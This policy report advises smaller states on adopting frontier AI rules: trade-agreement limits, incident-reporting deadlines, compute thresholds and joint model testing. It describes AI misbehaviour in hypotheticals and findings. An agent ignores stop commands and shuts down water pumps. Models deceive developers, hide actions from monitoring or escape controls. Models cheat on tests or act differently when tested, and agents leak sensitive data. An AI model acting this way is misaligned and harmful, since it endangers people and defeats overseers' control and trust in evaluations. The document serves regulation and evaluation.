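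The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Singapore and Britain, has a narrower ban on government demands for source code. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It has no express exception for regulators, so a government that demanded code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, for example by showing that the demand was necessary to protect life or health. Because the United States is not a member, an American developer could invoke the clause only if an affiliate in a member country owned the software. Canada and Japan must protect American companies under the other two agreements, but the CPTPP alone restricts Australia or Chile much less than a company's lawyers may suggest.

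These clauses don't cover most of what a safety regulator needs. A developer can hand over a safety report, a list of incidents or an account for testing the model without disclosing its source code. It is less clear whether the clauses cover model weights. A computer calculates weights during training, whereas programmers write source code, but a company could argue that the weights express an algorithm. The ban clearly covers training code.

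The wording of the exception matters more for general rules than for single cases. A regulator that asks one company for its code after a break-in is conducting a specific investigation, but a statute that makes every developer deposit its code before release sets a condition of sale, which the clauses forbid. In the EU, the Commission first asks for information and can then evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. Under the July rules, each decision demanding access must be proportionate to its purpose. The Commission can also forbid the developer to log what the testers do if the test's integrity or confidentiality requires it.

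A smaller state can copy that sequence without breaching most agreements, but it should check the current text of each, because governments renegotiate them. Its trade ministry should also check whether any new agreement contains a version of the ban without the exception for regulators. If one does, the state should ask for the exception before signing, while the other side still wants something in return.

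## Checking whether the rules fit: definitions, thresholds and deadlines

Whichever legal link a ministry chooses, it adopts a foreign duty along with a definition of the models covered, a threshold, a list of harms and reporting deadlines. If one of these fits badly, a developer can comply fully with the new law and still have no obligations to the country. Officials can find most mismatches before parliament votes by comparing the legal texts and testing them on a hypothetical model and incident.

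### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues compares 101 laws, codes, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept a text if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models.

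The team then divided each text into provisions, normally one per section, and recorded who has to do what, how firmly the requirement is worded and what follows a breach. Unusually, it also recorded missing rules. If a full search found no rule on incident reporting in Peru, for example, and an outside expert could not name one, the team logged a "confirmed absence". The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Claude, an AI model, helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

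The binding 22 percent amounts to 85 provisions, of which the EU has 26 and Brazil 18. Britain has 12, but all come from two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on model providers. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision in force, but these include France and Germany, where EU law applies directly, and apparently the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding text covers a financial free zone in Dubai. The other seven (Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland) have no binding law on these models.

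Binding duties on developers are even rarer. Outside the EU, the study found no binding rule in force that requires model providers to report serious incidents. It leaves out the United States and China, so it doesn't count California's rule. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and 90 let the party that built or uses a system test it itself.

The study finds that only the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its chapter on evaluation also counts Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act as one. The finding is right in substance, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to obtain certification before they offer high-impact AI. Korea's firmer duty, to assess and reduce risks, is in a different article and applies only above a compute threshold. Nobody on the study team read Korean fluently, and the team relied on AI translation with checks, so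 an official who needs to rely on this reading should have a Korean lawyer read both articles.

Schwab and colleagues describe the overall pattern as similar form and different force. Nearly every government has covered the same few subjects in similar words, drawn from the same EU, OECD and G7 documents, but governments differ on whether anyone has to obey. Kenya and the EU, for example, both have provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting, so they look alike in a table of topics. But Kenya's provisions are in a strategy, a code of practice and a bill, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law.

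Rules with similar wording may start to apply at different points. Four places, for example, have a rule about losing control of an AI system. Ethics principles in the Emirates say that systems must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice obliges its signers not to proceed under certain conditions. No two of these rules start to apply at the same point, so satisfying one may not show a developer whether it satisfies the others.

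Companies may also follow guidance that isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. In Chile, a consumer agency's recommendation led commercial websites to make their chatbots identify themselves as AI. These effects came to light only in the study's interviews, which were with experts for just three countries.

The study's four subject areas come from the AI Act, the OECD's definitions and the G7's work, so the EU was bound to score well. The team also counted roughly one provision per section, so a long guideline counts for more than a short statute. The percentages describe this hand-picked sample, and an official in Indonesia or Mexico cannot assume that they hold for neighbouring countries.

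A copied rule most easily goes wrong in its definitions. The study found 52 definitions in seventeen jurisdictions. Of these, 27 define generative AI, which means AI that produces text, images or other content, and only eight define general-purpose AI. Singapore's framework covers any system that generates content, so it includes a small image tool but excludes a very capable model that only classifies or plans. Only the EU and Korea use a compute threshold or let an authority designate a model. In the other fifteen jurisdictions, each company has to decide whether a description fits its product, and its lawyers may well conclude that it does not.

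A definition also determines who has the duty. If it describes a model, the duty falls on the developer. If it describes a system, meaning a model plus everything needed to run it, the duty may fall on a bank or hospital that has assembled one. Eight of the definitions refer only to "AI" or "technology" and don't make clear who has the duty.

### The four laws side by side

The table below compares the regimes a smaller state is most likely to copy, as of early December 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice, which supplies the deadlines.

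| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026, but incident deadlines were still in draft in August |
| Who is covered | Any company placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Two tiers of developer, much as in California | Operators of a model that passes the threshold, uses the most advanced technology and poses a wide, serious risk |
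| Compute threshold | 10^25, as a presumption the company can contest | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, plus the two other conditions |
| Harms that count as an incident | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disrupted critical infrastructure; in the Code, also serious security breaches | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | Close to California's | Serious safety incidents; the Act names no catastrophic risks |
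| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 7 days, in the September 2025 draft |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Ministry of Science and ICT |
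| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU's deadlines come from the Code, so they bind only companies that signed its safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and the AI Act itself requires it only to report "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as a chain of four parts: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. By that test the Act's duty on model developers is incomplete, because it sets no date after which a report is late. Only three provisions in the study include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules for AI systems, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. A country that copies the Act without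 the Code's timetable would also lack a fixed deadline for model developers.

California's fine applies only to large developers, according to the statute as Kodama and Chen quote it. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but that clause sets no penalty for failing to do so. Korea's fine is small, and the ministry imposes it only on a company that has ignored an order to correct the problem, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

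The EU and California lists of reportable harms each include incidents that the other leaves out. Suppose a chatbot persuades a teenager to stop taking insulin, and the teenager dies. In the EU, this counts as a death to which a model contributed, and a developer that signed the Code has ten days to report it. California's categories do not cover it, because nobody lost control of the model and a single death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a model in ordinary use hides what it is doing from the developer's monitoring, and nobody is hurt. California requires a report if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has clearly grown. The EU's Code treats an event without harm or a security breach as a near miss, and the company judges whether it is important enough to report to the AI Office in an update to its safety documents.

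A health ministry worried about the first case should therefore use the EU's list, and a ministry worried about early warnings of dangerous behaviour should look at California's. Using both lists adds little work for a developer, because it already has to watch for both kinds of event.

### A model between the two thresholds

Marlow, a hypothetical company in San Francisco with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model using 6×10^25 operations and releases it worldwide in January 2027.

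The model is at six times the EU threshold. Marlow has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but unless the Commission agrees, all the Act's duties on models with systemic risk apply.

The model is at 60 percent of California's threshold. The state's frontier law applies to Marlow only if the company has begun to train a model above that threshold. Even then, the law does not apply to this model, because the safety framework and incident reports concern only models above the threshold. A reader who sees Marlow's framework on its website could easily assume that it covers everything Marlow sells. New York and Korea use the same threshold, so nothing is due there either.

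If Chile had passed a law in 2026 with California's threshold, Marlow would have no obligations to Chile for this model. With the EU's threshold, Chile could ask for the evaluation Marlow had already prepared for Brussels. The choice of threshold matters more to Chile than almost anything else in the law, and either choice would place very little burden on Marlow.

Whether the law covers a model can also change after release. In June, Marlow trains the model further with another 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. California counts this later training, so the total reaches 1.1×10^26 operations and the law now covers the model. If Marlow has kept the product's name, a national register that lists models by name and release date would miss the change.

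### A serious incident with a larger model

Marlow also sells a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, which is above every threshold in the table. Maintenance firms use it as an agent to update the software that runs water pumps. One weekend the agent ignores commands to stop and shuts down pumping stations in Valencia and Santiago de Chile. A hospital patient in Valencia dies, and several people in Santiago need treatment. Marlow, which has signed the EU's Code, discovers all this and its model's role at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

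| Report due | Rule | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | California, 24 hours | Police or a public safety agency with authority over the incident | Only if people are still in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 3 March | EU Code, 2 days | AI Office | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York, 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Death after loss of control |
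| Monday 8 March | Korea, 7 days | Science ministry | Only if the draft notice is in force unchanged and the model meets Korea's other two conditions |
| Thursday 11 March | EU Code, 10 days | AI Office | Death |
| Tuesday 16 March | California, 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Death after loss of control |
| No date | Chile | Nobody | No duty on the developer |

While the cause remains unresolved, the EU's Code also requires an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must explain the root cause and the chain of events, the part a water regulator in Santiago would most want to read.

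The Korean entry is uncertain because the ministry had not finished the rule when Korea's act took effect. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 draft, which set a seven-day deadline. On 24 August 2026, the software industry group BSA was still asking the ministry to postpone a notice on the same safety duties, in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*. An official who copied Korea's act in the spring of 2026 would have copied a reporting system without a final deadline.

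The reporting deadlines in the table also run from different moments: in California, when the developer discovers the incident; in the EU, when it learns that its model was involved; and in New York, when it determines that an incident has occurred. Marlow had all the facts by Monday morning, but a company that suspects its model and needs ten days to be sure could still report to New York on time. A small state that wants early warning should start the reporting period at reasonable suspicion and allow the first report to be incomplete.

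California's wording does not limit the duty to harm inside the state, so Marlow would tell the state's emergency office about a death in Spain. It would tell Chile nothing about people injured in Santiago. The water company there must send an early warning within three hours, because Chile's cybersecurity law requires this of operators of essential services. But the company can report only that its pumps stopped. It doesn't know that the same agent did the same thing in Valencia.

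The developer would also have owed the government no report if the pumps had been in Canada, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents with general-purpose AI in any of these places, or in Chile. Britain has only a non-binding template that asks companies to have reporting procedures, and Kenya has promised a reporting channel but not built it. These governments depend on somebody abroad to pass the report on, which requires an agreement on exchanging confidential information.

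### Why a copied threshold can miss its target

The advantage of using training compute rather than capability as a legal test is that a company knows the figure before it knows what the model can do. The test works as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute, which was a reasonable assumption when the EU, California and Korea chose their thresholds.

Data Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 weakened the case for using a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify frontier models. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as part of a debate with OpenAI about how to slow AI development. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology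 news site IT之家. Another IT之家 report, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier.

A country that copied California's 10^26 threshold to catch the leading models would therefore miss most of Anthropic's releases for the year, though not necessarily the strongest. Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model, so an official who wants to know should ask the company.

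McCandlish also said that a rule based only on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The incident involved OpenAI's models, and he conceded that Anthropic cannot see other companies' training figures, so OpenAI would need to confirm the claim. His explanation for the general trend, that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, is better supported because it rests on Anthropic's own work. If developers learn to reach the same capability with a third of the computing, a model as capable as one that was just above the threshold last year would fall well below it this year.

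The Korean government proposed its threshold before any model had met it, expecting that such models would appear, according to The Asia Business Daily. More capable models have appeared since, but if their developers used better methods rather than more training compute, Korea's safety duties may still apply to very few of them.

Anthropic supported California's law, accepting its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule that would cover more of its own models, but it already has to meet the EU's 10^25 threshold and would have little new work to do.

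Choosing a different single number would not solve the problem. OpenAI has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that this figure ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his examples, which are scored on a general capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss than the later o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

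Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and outside auditors working inside the companies. A ministry with five staff cannot run such a system. It can use the lower threshold, which means only a little extra reading, and add a power to designate models below that threshold. The EU and Korea both have this power, and the Commission can also change the EU's threshold without new legislation. A smaller state that lacks the expertise to designate models could apply its rules to any model the EU has designated, which is a narrow form of recognition.

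In countries with their own developers, such as Korea and Canada, the lower threshold could subject companies that train large models to duties written with much richer firms in mind. California's second test, annual revenue above $500 million, is one way to spare them the heavier duties. Using revenue alone would be a mistake, because a new company can train a dangerous model before it has any customers.

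### Whether the law and the company count the same compute

A computing threshold is useful only if the developer and the regulator count the same things. Developers use computing to pretrain a frontier model on large amounts of text, then to fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning, and they choose how much to use in these later stages. Some also use existing models to write synthetic text for the new model to learn from. Failed runs and experiments use computing too, though they never become part of the product.

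California's law counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer, but it does not mention synthetic data. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for all training and 3×10^25 to generate synthetic data. If another country adopts California's threshold of 10^26 operations with the EU's method of counting, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law applies. If it adopts California's method too, the developer can argue that the total is 8×10^25 and that the law does not apply.

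Anthropic's statement raises the same question, since a figure for pretraining alone would be a poor guide to the total. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified on social media that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. That makes it broadly comparable with California's definition. The comparison with the EU's definition is less certain because it is unclear whether the figure includes synthetic data.

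Estimates of the computation used in one training run can also differ. Baker Botts reports that Korea's draft guidelines allow companies to calculate it from the model's design, estimate it statistically, or read it from hardware logs. The Commission's guidelines let a company choose its method if it believes the estimate is within 30 percent of the true figure. An error of that size makes no difference for Marlow's first model, because the range around its estimate of 6×10^25, from 4.2×10^25 to 7.8×10^25, contains neither threshold. But a model that its developer puts at 9×10^25 could be at 1.17×10^26, which is above the higher threshold. A law should therefore require a company to notify the regulator when its estimate comes within 30 percent of a threshold, and to state the method it used.

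### Reports that go through older channels

Schwab and colleagues found eight provisions that send reports about AI through existing channels for matters such as cyberattacks, financial crime or privacy breaches. Seven of the eight are in guidance without legal force. India sends reports of some AI incidents through its computer emergency team, Israel uses the channel it already has for reports of suspected money laundering, and Korea's financial supervisor uses its existing system for reports of incidents at banks.

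There are good reasons to do this. The supervisor already knows the firms, staff are already reachable, and a bank that ignores its supervisor risks more than a fine. Financial authorities issued 15 of the study's 55 recommendations from bodies that can enforce them. Financial rules also require firms to look for common causes behind separate incidents, which no AI text in the study does.

But each older channel covers only the harm it was designed for. Suppose the Nairobi bank's chatbot gives a customer working instructions for making a poisonous gas, and an employee notices the conversation in the logs. Nobody has broken into the bank's computers, so the cyber rules don't apply. The chatbot has revealed no personal data, so the bank doesn't have to report to the privacy regulator. The bank's services kept running, and the customer made no suspicious payment. The chatbot's most dangerous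 failure therefore triggers none of the three channels, and the developer may never learn that its safeguards failed.

Some authorities have changed what firms report but kept the existing reporting channels. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told banks to report suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes, and it can identify those reports later. India's computer emergency response team added AI-assisted attacks to the events that firms must report within six hours. Korea's financial guidelines go further than the EU's Code in one respect, because they call for a report when an incident may happen, before any harm occurs. But they are voluntary and set no deadline or penalty.

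Even when each channel works, no authority has the job of combining the reports. Every duty in the study requires one organisation to report on what it controls. If the same model fails at two banks, a hospital and a phone company, three regulators may each receive one or two odd reports, and none will have reason to suspect the model. The cheapest fix is to add a field for the model's name and version to every existing form, and to send one official a copy of each report where it is filled in. The OECD has proposed a common list of 29 items for the rest of the form.

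India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of punishment, and an advisory committee to its central bank recommended tolerance for financial firms that report promptly and in good faith. Schwab and colleagues point out that India is the only jurisdiction in their sample that deliberately omits the penalty. This may suit a small country that needs hospitals and banks to admit mistakes. It is harder to defend for a developer with a legal department, because the developer will put duties that carry fines first.

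### Finding misfits before the law passes

A small team can check a draft with the following steps. It should write down its answers, because parliament and the companies will ask the same questions.

1. List ten models that people in the country use, including at least two that anyone can download. For each, write whether the draft covers it and which words decide that. Ask the developer for the training compute if it is not public, and record a refusal as an answer. If a model that worries the ministry falls outside the draft, change the definition or the number.

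2. Write down which kinds of computing count toward the threshold, then ask one developer to calculate a real model's total from that text alone. If its lawyers and engineers come back with different totals, the text isn't ready.

3. Invent four events: a death after bad advice, a loss of control that shuts down a public service, a theft of model weights, and a deception that harms nobody. For each, fill in who reports, to whom, by what date and with what penalty for silence. Every empty box is either a choice that the ministry can explain or a mistake.

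4. Take the same four events to the people who run the existing cyber, finance and privacy channels and ask whether their forms would accept them. Add a trigger where the answer is no. Ask also who would notice if all four events involved the same model.

5. Repeat the third step with the foreign law next to the draft. Where the foreign deadline is earlier, ask for a copy of that report on the same day. Where the foreign law requires no report, the company will have to write one specially, so keep the request short.

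6. Mark every foreign rule that has not started or is still a draft, as New York's and Korea's were in 2026, and name the official who will check it again. Give the minister the power to change the threshold by order, and set a date each year for repeating the first step with the models then in use.

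## Testing models jointly with other governments

If a law requires developers to submit safety reports, a ministry has the new job of judging whether the tests behind those reports were any good. People learn to do this mainly by running tests. A government with few such people can train more by testing models jointly with other governments. The main group for this joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

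### The Network

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Some take part through an AI security institute, others through another government office. The Network grew out of the AI summits and first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, chaired by the US institute. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), members agreed to cooperate on safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and information sharing.

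The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. When members met in Vancouver that July, they discussed renaming the Network too, but some objected, the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The members agreed to keep working together although their governments' policies were diverging. The Network adopted its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The earlier exercises had also been about measurement, so the new name mainly changed how governments describe the work.

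The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, NIST, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised to keep advocating for US interests. The concern for innovation predates the new name. When the Network launched in 2024, the US government already hoped it would help avoid a patchwork of global governance. These are one member's aims, and the Network's own documents refer to trust and adoption, but the US will probably resist any proposal to turn a shared method into a shared requirement.

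### Three exercises

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have carried out three joint exercises. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* covers a pilot in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of a test in ten languages that the Network first announced in February 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents, or AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The models tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the lessons about testing have remained more useful.

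| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, Britain for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B); only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Tasks | Three public tests: school maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; about 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
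| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 for data leaks and fraud |
| US part | Co-led; ran the multilingual test | Input and analysis on cybersecurity | Not a listed participant; supplied code for one hacking test |

The American role shrank after the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity part of the February exercise, but Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants. The other nine members took part in both 2025 exercises. In July, the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and American officials attended the Vancouver meeting where the Network released the results. The reports do not explain the change. The Network's two largest exercises went ahead without American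 leadership, which is useful for a smaller state to know.

### How a joint test works

Participants first agree on a question. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes wanted to know whether three teams testing the same model would get the same score. They used maths problems that strong models had nearly mastered, which were too easy for ranking models but good enough for comparing testers. In 2025 the members asked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, how safely AI agents behave, and whether one model can reliably grade another.

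They then choose models. Most of the models in the three exercises had published weights, so each team could run its own copy. The reports omit which model got which score. Testing unreleased models requires separate agreements with developers, which these exercises did not involve.

Translation takes more work than it seems to. For the February exercise, members translated 699 English prompts with a mix of software and human translators, and native speakers checked the results. Canada handled Cantonese, but the software kept switching to Mandarin. The Canadian team wrote the prompts for readers from Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law, which made some prompts useless. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping someone copy it would be legal there.

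To test agents, the testers also had to translate the simulated tools. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool fails and the model appears to be at fault. Members agreed to follow the coding habits of programmers who speak each language, and to translate a tool's name only where those programmers would, or where doing so might expose a weakness. Some tools were unrealistic. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, rejected commands that work on the real site, and agents kept using those commands.

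Test settings also affect the results, as the pilot showed. On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore first got 89.9 percent, against 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the text and how long the model could reason before it was cut off. Once these were corrected, Singapore got 96.2 percent with the same model, and the measured error rate fell from about 10 percent to under 4 percent.

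The three countries got different scores on the reading test, though none of them had made a mistake. Britain gave the model basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. Britain's score is closer to what a casual user would get. A regulator worried about misuse usually needs a score like the American one, which is closer to the best the model can do, because a criminal will also keep trying until something works. A regulator checking a hospital's chatbot needs scores obtained with the instructions the hospital uses.

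In the cybersecurity strand of the July 2025 exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same baseline test and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or taking away one of the agent's tools had little effect. Doubling the amount of text the agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no extra solved tasks. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues call the affected model E, while UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, calls it F, so anyone quoting the result should check the full report. The choice of hacking tasks mattered more than any setting. UK AISI advises trying several settings on a handful of tasks before a full run, since nobody can tell in advance which settings a new model will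 be sensitive to.

Members rarely all run every test. In February, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Dividing the work this way keeps costs down and avoids some accidental differences, but it leaves fewer teams able to notice a mistake in the shared setup. In July, France and South Korea ran variations with other models, which is a low-cost compromise.

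After scoring, the teams have to decide which differences are real. The agent test had 156 tasks in each language and one run per model. By a standard calculation, a pass rate near 46 percent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most gaps between languages could be chance. Repeating a test helps up to a point. On one of the hacking tests, models solved about half the tasks on some of their ten attempts and failed them on others, but most of the reduction in uncertainty came from the first five attempts. Faults in the test environment can also lower a score. The models ran into problems such as missing files on 13 to 40 percent of the hacking tasks they failed.

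The last step is to settle disagreements between graders. An AI grader can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but in February it disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model under test explained what was needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, and the human grader rejected it because the detail amounted to encouragement.

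Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow every step they take. In July, the verdicts of the two grading models differed from people's in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. People also disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In response, the members wrote detailed guides, added a "not applicable" category and used the human verdict in the published figures. In July they also kept the models' verdicts off the human graders' sheet, after graders had said that seeing them could influence their judgement.

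### Singapore and South Korea test agents together

The July 2025 pass rates averaged 46 percent for one agent and 23 percent for the other, far below the 85 and 74 percent of acceptable answers in the February language test. Agents may well be harder to make safe, but the July pass rates also don't separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. An agent that tried an ordinary task but could not work the tools could count as a failure, just like one that sent a password to a stranger.

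Singapore and South Korea fixed this in a test of their own. Singapore published a first account in January 2026, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) followed in June with the full one. The two institutes gave three agents twelve everyday tasks, such as preparing files for new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. They wanted to see whether the agents would leak sensitive data in normal work, with no one trying to trick them.

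Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, and the institutes scored correctness and safety separately. They worded the criteria as facts. For example, a grader checked whether any email contained an API key (a password for software), not whether it contained "sensitive information". If an agent never sent the email, that criterion did not apply. The institutes tracked how often this happened, because otherwise an agent that gave up early would look safe. None of the three agents completed all the tasks both correctly and safely, and agents that finished a task had often read or passed on data they didn't need.

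The institutes agreed on the tasks and criteria, but each built its own test environment. South Korea's agent could consult a simulated user at any point, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user. A result that appears in both environments is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. Most of the tools were local copies with no internet access, so mistakes in them could not affect the outside world, but the tests used a real workspace on the messaging service Slack. After the escapes of summer 2026, partners in any agent test should agree on such precautions before the first run.

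Most smaller states could more realistically copy a test of this size than the Network's large exercises. This test involved two institutes and twelve tasks, and no larger regulator took part.

### What the Network agrees on

The Network works out its shared methods by discussion. In San Diego in December 2025, members met researchers and companies and looked for points that everyone accepted. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight. For example, testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and write conclusions that non-specialists can understand. The document also lists five open questions that the participants could not settle.

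Britain, as coordinator, then led the work of turning the list into guidance. The result, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came out in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for outside testers who use existing tests and let software or another model do the grading. In short, it asks them to do the following:

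1. Write down why the test is taking place and exactly what it should measure, before choosing any tasks.
2. Survey the public tests and read some of the questions. Avoid tests that leading models have already mastered, and consider whether the models may have seen the answers in training.
3. Score every model in the same way. Instructions and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
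4. Divide the questions into three groups. Use two to five for a first look and roughly 70 to 80 percent for improving the instructions. Keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen until the final run.
5. Record the model's version, the company that hosts it, whether its safeguards were on, and every setting tried, including those discarded. Keep the full logs.
6. Start with a small trial, read the transcripts, compare the machine grader with human graders on a sample, and report the margin of error.

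The fourth step prevents the common mistake of improving the instructions on the same questions a team reports, which makes the score too high. The Network also warns that some models cheat, for instance by looking up answers online, and that others behave differently when they notice a test. Testers can search transcripts for signs of this, but they have no reliable way to detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

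The guidance does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, agents, or how much a model helps a person do harm. The Network's exercises in February and July 2025 were about safeguards and agents, so an official who wants to repeat either has to work from the exercise reports. Leaving out interpretation is more awkward, because in 2024 members named it as an area for common approaches. Members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

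Three members have published answers to some of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing a whole system rather than only its model. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as biological weapons data or methods for breaking safeguards. France advised testers with little money or time to begin with the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, and to try a light test before a thorough one. That is probably the best advice for a ministry with five staff. The Network has not settled whether testers should tie each test to a theory of how harm would occur, how flexible report templates should be, or whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

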